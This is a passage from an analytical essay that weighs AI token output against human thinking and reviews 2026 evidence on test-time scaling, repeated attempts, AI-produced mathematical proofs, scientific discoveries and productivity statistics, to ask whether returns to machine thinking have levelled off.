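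This also affects the estimates of output. If agents accounted for five sixths of all tokens and read 25 tokens for each one they wrote, and people's use accounted for the rest at a ratio of 8 to 1, models would have written about one token in 20. Kindig's 370 trillion would then include about 19 trillion tokens of output, less than half of the 41 trillion used above. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, though, so agents probably account for a smaller share of tokens worldwide.

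The comparison with speech is unfair to people because it counts the reasoning that models write before they answer, even if the user never sees it, but leaves out what people think before they speak. Thompson estimates that reasoning models use 10 to 40 times as many tokens per question, while his human total of 176 trillion excludes inner speech. A fair comparison would either leave out the hidden reasoning or include inner speech, and either change would lower AI's share.

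Hidden reasoning is also the part of AI output that most resembles thinking, so ignoring it would be odd. Kindig cites a study of OpenRouter in which reasoning models' share of traffic rose from almost nothing at the start of 2025 to more than half by the end. If a model now writes 5,000 tokens to answer a question that used to take 200, it may be thinking 25 times as much, but the user still gets one answer.

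Token counts also leave out some machine thinking. A model performs billions of operations before it writes each token, and some of this work may go toward words that come much later. Kimi K2.6 uses about 64 billion operations per token and GPT-5 perhaps up to 600 billion, so the computation per token can differ nearly tenfold between models.

Quality varies even more than computation. In the first half of 2026, companies took up what SemiAnalysis calls "tokenmaxxing", treating heavy use of AI as a goal in itself. Uber spent its annual budget for two coding agents in four months, then limited employees to $1,500 a month each unless they got approval for more. Meta's staff used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million tokens of output per employee per day. At 240,000 tokens per worker per day, that is equivalent to giving each employee four extra colleagues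 who did nothing but think. Thompson also records a single OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days. At 25 to 1, that is equivalent to more than 3,000 such colleagues. It is very unlikely that Meta's staff or the OpenAI employee got close to that much extra work done.

Words are also a poor measure of what people do with their brains. A carpenter can see that a shelf isn't level, a driver can judge the gap between two lorries, and a mathematician can turn a shape around in her head, all without using words. A token count leaves this out. Brain computation includes it, so it is a fairer measure of everything brains do, but it is a worse measure of reasoning. About four fifths of the brain's nerve cells are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. If only a tenth of the brain's operations contributed to reasoning, and all of the chips' operations did,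 the machine share would rise from 0.5% to 5%.

### Where the premise holds

The table uses Kindig's total, the 8 to 1 ratio and Carlsmith's central estimate. The last column assumes that token output grows 4.7-fold to tenfold a year and chip capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, but compute may not keep growing that fast, for the reasons given in the previous section.

| Unit | Humanity | AI | AI's share | AI catches up |
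|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words spoken and written, in tokens a day | 176 trillion | 41 trillion | 23% | 2027 |
| Words in people's heads, in tokens a day | 4,000 trillion | 41 trillion | 1% | 2028 or 2029 |
| Brain computation | 8.3 billion brains | 40 million brains | 0.5% | 2032 |
| Researchers' thinking, in tokens a day | 2 trillion | 41 trillion, mostly not research | About 2,000% | Already, if 5% of output is research |

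AI therefore does not do more thinking than humanity when measured in the two units that come closest to covering all human thinking, and the estimates would have to be very wrong to change that. In spoken and written words, AI probably still produced less than humanity in mid-2026, though it may produce more within a year. AI is clearly ahead only when all of its output is compared with the thinking of researchers alone.

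This largely explains why the world looks much the same. In the earlier hypothetical, machines devote half as large a share of their thinking to research as people do, and do it half as well. If their total thinking is 1% of humanity's, they add 0.25% to the world's research effort. Nobody should expect to notice such a small increase, even if returns to thinking haven't diminished at all.

The argument is stronger if it compares AI with researchers instead of all of humanity. If 5% of AI's output went to research, and each token were worth as much as a researcher's, the world's research effort would have roughly doubled, and a lack of new discoveries would be real evidence of low returns. But at METR's rate of machine tokens per hour of human work, the same 5% would add only 3% to 28% to the world's research effort.

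## What longer and parallel thinking buys

A token count measures the amount of machine thinking, but ten times as many tokens can improve an answer a lot or hardly at all. People can spend the extra tokens on one longer attempt or on many attempts from which they keep the best. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, describe a third method, in which a program scores half-finished attempts and continues only the promising ones. They warn against treating the tokens spent on all three as one budget, because the methods fail in different ways. A long attempt can get stuck on an early mistake, while many attempts are of little use if nobody can tell which one is right.

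### Longer attempts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, contains the best-known chart of the effect of longer reasoning. The chart plots o1's score on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, against the logarithm of inference compute, and the points lie close to a straight line. Ord reads it as showing a rise from 20% to 80% for 100 times the compute, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the line is probably the steep middle of an S-shaped curve.

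*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on harder tests. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave six models from 2025 and early 2026 much larger token budgets than testers usually allow and let them submit unlimited answers. The last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

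| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
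| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks negligible, but the budget grew by little more than a third. HealthBench is much closer to a true plateau, since 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing to the score. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, so some of these gains came from extra guesses. A user who needs one final answer would gain less.

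Repeated independent attempts are a useful standard of comparison. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Agents Slow Down* that such attempts raise a model's Elo, a rating borrowed from chess, linearly with the logarithm of compute. In a simple contest, one side makes k attempts, the other makes m, and the side with the best attempt wins. If all the attempts come from the same model, each is equally likely to be the best, so the first side's odds of winning are k to m. An Elo lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds 400 points.

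Liu and colleagues found that after an agent had filled its memory and summarised the contents a few times, its rating rose no faster than this line, and often more slowly. At that point, its user might do better to start again. Expert human contestants in programming competitions improved faster than the line. The agents seemed to learn much less than people do about a problem while working on it.

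### Why some models gain more

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied why some models benefit more than others from extra running time. They followed ten models through 71 long research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up code for AI chips, and recorded the best solution found by each checkpoint. They also reduced each model's scores on 29 other benchmarks to five numbers. For each kind of task, one weighted sum of those numbers gives the model's starting level a, and another gives its growth rate g. If q is the score as a fraction of the maximum and t is the running time, measured in multiples of the time to the first checkpoint,

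q/(1 − q) = a × tᵍ

Suppose two models both score 20% at the first checkpoint, but one has a g of 0.2 and the other 0.6. With five times the running time, the first reaches 26% and the second 40%. Something like this happened on the formal mathematics tasks, where Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores and then moved apart.

Zheng and colleagues found that the abilities behind a high final score differ from those behind continued improvement. In systems and software engineering, models that did better on practical coding tests tended to reach higher final scores, while those that did better on scientific reasoning tests tended to make more progress late in the run. But each comparison included only five models, so the patterns could easily be due to chance.

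Curves fitted to the early part of the runs predicted later average scores with a typical error of 2.3 points. Assuming no further progress would have given an error of 3.1 points, so the curves were a modest improvement.

Average scores rose from 38.3 at the second checkpoint to 44.9 at the last. The share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last. That drop is about what logarithmic returns would produce, so it doesn't by itself suggest an approaching plateau. The first interval doubled the running time, while the last added only a fifth or a quarter. If models had the same chance of improving in every doubling, the share would have fallen to roughly 40%.

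Stopping early can still make sense for someone paying by the hour. Zheng and colleagues designed a rule that ends a run when the expected gain no longer justifies the cost. In tests on recorded runs, the rule saved about a third of the time and lost 2% to 3% of the score.

### What longer tasks cost

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) uses a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. A person's hourly cost stays about the same however long the task is. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and $120 an hour, as much as a human engineer, on two-hour tasks. The total cost rose from roughly $10 to $240, or about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long.

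Ord suspects that the chart overstates the cost of OpenAI's models, perhaps several times over. If it overstates both figures by the same factor, the ratio of 25 is still right. He also found that models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour, but the correlation was weak and the chart covered few models.

GPT-5 went from costing about a ninth as much as a person to costing as much as one. Redwood Research's point that bigger jobs naturally cost more can't explain that rise, because it is measured against a person's cost for the same job. But the figures describe one model near the limit of its ability. A better model can do a two-hour task without getting near its limit, and may do it cheaply.

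Part of the extra cost comes from rereading. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test on very long programming jobs, most of the tokens were instructions and earlier output that the agents had already processed. The agent in the previous section's example processed 1.5 million tokens in 50 steps. In 500 steps it would process about 60 million, or 40 times as many tokens for ten times as many steps. Discounts for stored text lower the bill, as do occasional summaries, but a summary may leave out something the agent needs later.

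Heavy token use also doesn't indicate good work. When *SWE-Marathon* ranked the runs on each task by tokens used, the fifth that used the fewest passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) likewise found no higher success with more tokens, although the most expensive runs on a problem cost twice as much as the cheapest. This doesn't prove that extra tokens do harm, because runs that are going badly tend to last longer. One agent in *SWE-Marathon* made the same tool call 877 times in a row.

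### Many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 1%, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time, and at least one of about 460 succeeds 99% of the time. A model that scores 1% on a test doesn't necessarily have a 1% chance on each problem, so repeated attempts may not help it this much. The table shows three models that score 1% with a single attempt.

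| Attempts per problem | 1% chance on every problem | 2% chance on half, none on the rest | Certain on one problem in 100, no chance on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 1% |

If half the problems are beyond a model's ability, it can't score above 50% no matter how many attempts it gets. The second and third models score nearly the same as the first on a single attempt, and the differences between them become clear only with repeated attempts.

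Real results often fall well below the first column. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) describes a test in which a model must work out a hidden program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Direct answers had an average pass rate of 14.6%. If every problem had been equally hard, at least one of 40 attempts would have succeeded 99.8% of the time, but the best of 40 had a pass rate of only 40.3%. Some of the shortfall may come from picking the wrong attempt, but much of it probably comes from problems that the model had almost no chance of solving.

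The formula also explains why extra attempts help a model of middling skill most, a pattern that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes. Ten attempts raise a success rate of 20% to 89%, but they raise a rate of 0.1% to only 1% and a rate of 95% to nearly 100%.

Each attempt also has to be long enough to make progress. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, at least one of the ten short runs was correct on 61% of the questions, compared with 42% for the long run. On FrontierMath, the difference was less than three percentage points. Ten runs overtook one at a total budget of about 220,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but not until between 5 and 10 million tokens on TerminalBench.

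*SEAR* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that write programs to control robots. One long session beat three sessions a third as long by 14.5 to 31.9 points for four of the five models. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually first succeeded within the length of a short session and gained only 2.9 points from the long one.

### Choosing the right attempt

The formula counts a success if any of the attempts is correct, but someone or something still has to identify the correct one. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI entered a model based on o1 that could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points when software chose the submissions using test cases and a learned scoring function. Choosing at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal, because the contest's grader picked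 out the correct programs.

Without a grader, the simplest way to choose among several attempts is to take a vote. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on AIME with one attempt per problem and 83% with a vote among 64. In *StarOR* (2026), voting among 32 attempts solved 24.9% of mathematical optimisation problems, about double the 12.5% solved with two attempts, but used 16 times as many tokens.

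Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a large enough vote will nearly always be wrong, though a perfect checker would nearly always find the right answer among the same answers. On graduate-level science questions, a vote among 64 answers raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and it slightly lowered the score on the biology questions. The model evidently kept repeating the same wrong answers.

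An imperfect checker also limits how much extra attempts can help. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and a checker accepts all of these along with 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the answers it accepts are then wrong, however many attempts the model makes. If the checker accepted only 0.1% of the wrong ones, 91% of the accepted answers would be right. If the checker gives scores and the user takes the highest-scoring answer, more attempts can even make the result worse, as Hariri and colleagues point out. With more attempts, it is more likely that at least one wrong answer gets a high score.

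Repeated attempts are most useful when results can be checked quickly and reliably, as with formal proofs or programs that have good tests. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model. About 20 helped, and together they made training about 11% faster. This 3% success rate was good enough because each change could be tested in a five-minute training run, but it would be impractical if each test were a year-long drug trial.

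### A billion runs of one model

Copies of a model have identical parameters, so they have the same knowledge and gaps. Their answers differ mainly because a computer picks each token partly at random from the tokens to which the model assigns a high probability. Each run is therefore a new random sample from a model with the same biases.

A string of failures is therefore evidence that the next attempt will also fail. One model in the table has a 2% chance per attempt on half the problems and no chance on the rest. After it fails 100 times on one problem, the probability that it can't solve that problem rises from 50% to 88%, and the chance that its next attempt succeeds falls from 1% to about 0.2%.

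This weakens the argument that machines already think more than humanity and have achieved little by it. Low returns from running more copies of a model don't imply low returns from better models. Even if machine tokens outnumbered human thoughts, a billion runs of one model would not be a billion different minds. If a problem needs an idea the model never produces, all billion runs fail, but a better model that produces it once in every hundred attempts would probably solve the problem within a few hundred runs.

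Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, make a similar point with a robot that picks apples faster than a person but can't reach the top of the tree. If λ is the share of apples within its reach, r its picking rate and x the money spent on it, the share left on the tree is

λe⁻ʳˣ + (1 − λ)

Spending more on an agent helps it find only the improvements within its reach, and finding the rest takes a more capable agent. By one estimate, agents in March 2026 could improve well-studied algorithms by as much as a professional would in somewhere between a week and a month. A second run would add less than the first, so "two agents are not as good as two humans". That conclusion depends partly on the assumption that people can find every possible improvement. Real researchers also share textbooks and fashions, so their attempts aren't fully independent either.

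Correlated errors matter only when many runs work on the same problem or on problems that need the same missing idea. A billion runs that answer a billion different emails don't duplicate one another's work, so a lack of variety can't explain why machine thinking has been slow to transform routine office work.

Newer models also get better results from the same compute. McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations on six benchmarks, and the newer models solved more tasks on all six. On four, they also used fewer tokens for the tasks they solved. The two oldest models levelled off earliest on FrontierMath, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. The newer models gained less from parallel runs, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

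Different prompts, tools and assignments can restore some variety among copies. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing system without these differences, in which two agents built the same feature from the same starting code and got the same score. On another task, the system made its last improvement after 231 million tokens, then used nearly 770 million more while its agents kept declaring their solutions optimal.

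In Zhang and colleagues' own system, one copy of the model reads a summary of all the results and gives each worker a different experiment. On a task to speed up code for a chip, the system matched the best rival's final result with 68 million tokens instead of 986 million. Some of the gain comes from the short, fresh context each worker receives. But when Zhang and colleagues removed only the assignments, progress over the next 100 million tokens fell by 11% to 84%.

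Even well-organised copies may reduce the time a task takes more than the amount of thinking it needs. With the same total number of tokens, one worker and 15 workers produced almost equally fast chip code, but the 15 workers finished in 15 hours while the single worker took 98.

Dividing work among copies of a model can also take about as many tokens as getting a similar gain from repeated attempts. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), one model completed 8.3% of its tasks instead of 2.8% when separate copies managed, carried out and audited the work, but it wrote 3.6 times as many tokens. Using those tokens for independent attempts would have given a success rate of nearly 10% if every task had been equally hard and a perfect checker had chosen the answer. Without such a checker, the auditor may well be worth the extra tokens.

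Copies can solve even more problems when each one builds on what the last one learned. In the reverse-engineering test, 40 rounds of attempts guided by feedback passed 63.7% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the best of 40 separate attempts. Connected runs of a model can therefore solve some problems that the same number of separate runs can't.

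## Whether discoveries and output have levelled off

The argument that more machine thinking adds little depends on science and the economy looking much as they did before. Mathematics began to look different in the second half of 2026. There is less evidence of change elsewhere, and the usual economic statistics show no jump.

### The hundred most-discussed problems

Counts of solved problems are easy to inflate. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website where volunteers put their AI subscriptions to work on open problems. It opened on 26 November 2026 and reported 2,616 solutions by the following Monday. Many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and some agents had correctly proved a mistranslated version of the question. Quanta Magazine also reports that 111 problems posed by the Hungarian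 mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had updated the list.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoids most of this by ranking problems by how often papers mention them, which keeps out obscure number sequences. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, AI systems and people, many of them relying heavily on AI, resolved 32 in the six months before December 2026. That is more than mathematicians managed from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The old average was therefore less than one a year, and the new pace is about 70 times as fast.

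The number of mentions measures how famous a problem is, which isn't the same as how deep it is. But mathematicians had made these problems famous before any AI could solve them, so nobody chose them to suit AI.

djbinder also checked whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample disproves a general claim, and a computer can search through candidates very quickly, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. The suspicion was reasonable, but the numbers don't support it.

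This pace can't last, because at most 68 of the 100 problems are left, enough for about a year at the current rate. The rate of new solutions will then have to fall however good the models are, for the same reason that scores on a capped test flatten near the top.

### Four thousand attempts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

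In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) classify about 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as settling special cases. The model therefore fully solved around 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. Four days after the release, 42% of the 372 had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

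One of the results concerns equations built from whole numbers, additions and multiplications. The model proved that no computer program can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no program can do this for whole-number solutions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so the model was already building on its own work.

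It is hard to judge the model's limits from the 9%. A second identical pass would probably solve a smaller share of the remaining problems, since failures tend to repeat, but Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI could have tried much harder.

### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is never off by much more than √x. Before October 2026, mathematicians couldn't prove that the error stayed below x raised to any fixed power less than 1. OpenAI's October release brought the power down to 7/8. For x = 10²⁴, below which there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes, that allows an error of very roughly 10²¹, while the Riemann hypothesis would allow roughly 10¹².

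Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He had worked on it with an internal version of Claude. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he guided the work to a promising setting and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline of the advances behind the proof begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October.

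The Riemann proof is better evidence than most, because people had named the problem in advance as a test of AI. With the earlier results, AI companies may have been choosing famous problems that happened to suit their models. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof in 2035.

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which calculations have fast methods. The determinant and the permanent each turn a square grid of numbers into a single number by adding up the same products, but the determinant gives some of them a minus sign. There is a fast method for the determinant, but VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, with about 73,000 lines of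 Lean, according to *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*. In August, an OpenAI model had proved the much weaker result that any formula for the permanent must grow at least about as fast as the fourth power of the grid's size.

The record since the summer rules out a plateau in mathematics.

### Results per unit of compute

Total results can rise even while each unit of compute produces fewer of them. If OpenAI had used a thousand times as much compute to solve a hundred times as many problems, it would have solved a tenth as many per unit of compute. The companies have disclosed just enough for some rough estimates of this rate.

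In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, the model it was about to release, had solved ten major mathematics problems. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost customers about $2,000, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

In September OpenAI took on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the company's agents proved that a smooth flow can speed up without limit in a finite time. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens to produce the proof. That many tokens would cost $5.2 million at Claude Fable 5.2's list price, which is consistent with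 the "millions of dollars" in Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result in the October release took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into tokens and dollars.

| Results in 2026 | Tokens | Cost |
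|---|---|---|
| Ten problems, August | – | About $200 each |
| Navier–Stokes, September | 130 billion | Millions of dollars |
| 372 problems, October | 1 to 20 million each | $100 to $1,000 each |

The August and October figures exclude failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts in October cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million. That is about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is still very little for an open problem in mathematics.

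It also leaves out the cost of training. If the model had cost $1 billion to train and were used for nothing else, training would add about $2.7 million to the cost of each of the 372 results. But OpenAI can use the same model for other work, so only part of the training cost should count toward the mathematics.

At the earlier rate of 240,000 tokens per working day, each October result took the equivalent of two months to four years of one person's thinking, including failures. For a mathematician, settling a problem of this standard every four years would be good progress. Navier–Stokes took the equivalent of about 2,400 working years and used between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as an average October result.

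That gap looks like steeply diminishing returns on hard mathematical problems, though it probably exaggerates them. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours of a rival's success and was in a hurry. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours must have duplicated much of one another's work, and a smaller group of agents given more time might have needed far fewer tokens.

Results per unit of compute have almost certainly gone up across generations of models. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist whom Mowshowitz quotes, had spent years on one of the ten August problems. A month before the announcement, he tried GPT-5.5 on it, and the model made little progress. Astra solved it for a share of that $2,000. One person's attempt is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the finding by McFadyen and colleagues that newer models solve more tasks, often with fewer tokens.

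A cruder comparison supports the same conclusion. Before 2026, people never resolved more than four of the 100 most-discussed problems in a year. The current pace is equivalent to 64 a year, a rise of at least 16-fold, while the number of tokens that AI processes has been growing about tenfold a year. But nobody knows how much of that growth went to mathematics. If AI companies increased the share of their compute used for mathematics, results per token used for mathematics may have risen much less than these figures suggest, or even fallen.

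Part of the jump also came from people finally trying the models on these problems. After OpenAI announced the ten solutions, Alpöge gave the same problems to Claude Fable, an existing Anthropic model, with a generic prompt and no internet access. It solved five within a day. Claude Fable had evidently been able to solve those five for some time, so the models improved less suddenly than the burst of results in August suggests.

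Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how fast returns to compute diminish within a single model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* points out that the company has not said which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, notes that it gave no compute times for individual problems. Running the same model on the same list for three hours and then for thirty, and counting the solutions each time, would largely answer the question.

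The October results took very little of the world's machine thinking. At 1 to 20 million tokens per attempt, all 4,000 attempts together used between 4 and 80 billion tokens. AI writes about 41 trillion tokens a day, by the central estimate from earlier, so the whole effort used between eight seconds and three minutes of the world's output. A few results, including the one on prime numbers, took much more than the usual three hours. Since almost none of the world's machine thinking goes into research mathematics, we can infer very little about its returns from its total volume.

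### Proofs that nobody understands yet

A mathematical problem can now be solved before mathematicians fully understand the answer. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later. But James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, told the BBC that he thought nobody yet fully understood it, according to Globes.

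In September, 28 Fields medallists published an open letter, since signed by more than 8,000 colleagues, about how AI companies treat mathematics. They argued that using open problems to test new models could shut down lines of inquiry before they produced new techniques and questions. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that good conjectures are a limited resource. Mathematicians come up with new ones largely by struggling with old ones, so they may run out of good conjectures if machines remove that struggle.

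The letter describes a real risk, but early signs suggest that people can learn from these proofs. Others soon shortened the Riemann proof to 300,000 lines, then to 76,000, and Defector reports that Fields medallists are starting to understand it. Other papers already use the October result on prime numbers. If understanding matters more than answers, the returns to machine proofs will depend for a while on how fast people can read them.

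Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, which engineers use widely to split signals into frequencies. The new method reduces a factor of log n in the running time to (log n)^0.9999999999999. With a billion data points, that saves less than a trillionth of the work, and the method's extra overhead would surely outweigh the saving.

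Aaronson nevertheless expects practical uses once people understand the ideas behind the 372 results, because mathematics has usually spread into technology that way. Even a method with no practical value can prove that a supposed barrier doesn't exist, and someone may then find a better method. If he is right, the financial returns will come years after the intellectual ones.

### Other sciences

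No other science has a record this clear. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half used it every day. A scientist with a 40-hour week who put seven saved hours into equally useful research could do about 21% more.

That is an optimistic reading of what people say about their own time. Someone who saves an hour on a grant application may spend it on another application rather than on research. Even if the 21% were accurate, it would be hard to see from outside, because the number of important discoveries varies a lot from year to year.

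The same scientists reported something closer to a plateau. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. In many laboratories, testing has not kept up as ideas have become easier to produce. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing.

Hurricane forecasting offers firmer evidence, because forecasts can soon be checked against the weather. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that the three-day forecasts of Google DeepMind's model are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season through 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by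 up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well.

DeepMind's gain bears on the claim that chaos leaves little for intelligence to add. It came from a better model, so the older methods had evidently not reached the limit set by chaos. But the system is a specialised weather model that doesn't reason in words, so its success is better evidence about AI in general than about the value of writing more tokens.

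A less clear example comes from biology. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that the new system's function was still unknown in early October. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a team there. The team had shared that work with Claude, but Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic says it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations.

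If the Copenhagen team found the enzymes first, the agents did in a day what had taken people much longer, which is impressive, but they added little new knowledge. Until someone works out what the enzymes do, it is hard to say how much either group has discovered.

Machine thinking has failed outright on some problems. According to Defector, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, at least 20 times as many as an average October result took, without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. But physicists have failed at the same task for decades, and such a theory eventually needs an experiment to confirm it.

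### Output per hour and company profits

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. People who expected AI to transform the economy have good reason to be disappointed by both figures.

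Partial adoption explains much of this. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day. If each of them got 5% more done per hour and nobody else gained anything, total output per hour would rise by 0.8%. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

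| Extra output per daily user | Total gain in output per hour | Gain a year, over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 3.2% | 1.1 points |
| 100% | 16% | 5 points |

The last row is incompatible with growth of 2.1% unless output per hour would otherwise have been falling fast. The middle row is possible only if growth without AI would have been about 1% a year. So the 2.1% figure rules out a very large effect on the economy so far, but a useful one is still possible.

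It is an even poorer guide to the mathematical results, because the quarter ended six days before OpenAI's October release and seven weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A discovery also has to become a product, which customers then have to buy and learn to use, before it can raise output per hour.

Some discoveries will never appear in the productivity figure. OpenAI gave its proofs away, so they added nothing to measured sales. The figure also covers only the business sector, which excludes government and nonprofit institutions, and so most universities. If AI had doubled the pace of academic research in 2026, the figure would be almost the same.

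Total output can also overstate the benefits of AI. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and Axios attributed part of an upward revision to business investment in AI. A new data centre counts as output when a company builds it, whether or not anyone benefits from what it later computes.

McKinsey's figure counts companies that report any effect, however small. If AI raised profits by 1% at 37 of every 100 companies one year and by 10% at the same companies the next, the share would still be 37%. A flat share shows that the benefits are not spreading to more companies, but they could still be growing at the companies that already have them. AI can also cut costs without raising profits. If every company in an industry saves the same amount and competition forces prices down, the savings go to customers.

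### The plateau claim that survives

Mathematics is now a clear counterexample to the claim that intellectual returns have levelled off in general. But machine thinking has not yet visibly accelerated the economy as a whole or, on the evidence so far, most experimental science. This could be because returns in those areas are low, but slow adoption, a shortage of experiments or the small share of machine thinking that goes to research would also explain it.

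It should become easier over time to tell low returns from slow adoption. If half of all employees used AI every day and each got 20% more done, output per hour would be 10% higher. If use became that common and productivity still grew at about 2% a year for several years, slow adoption would no longer be a good explanation, and the case for low returns in ordinary work would be much stronger.

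## Limits on results other than thinking

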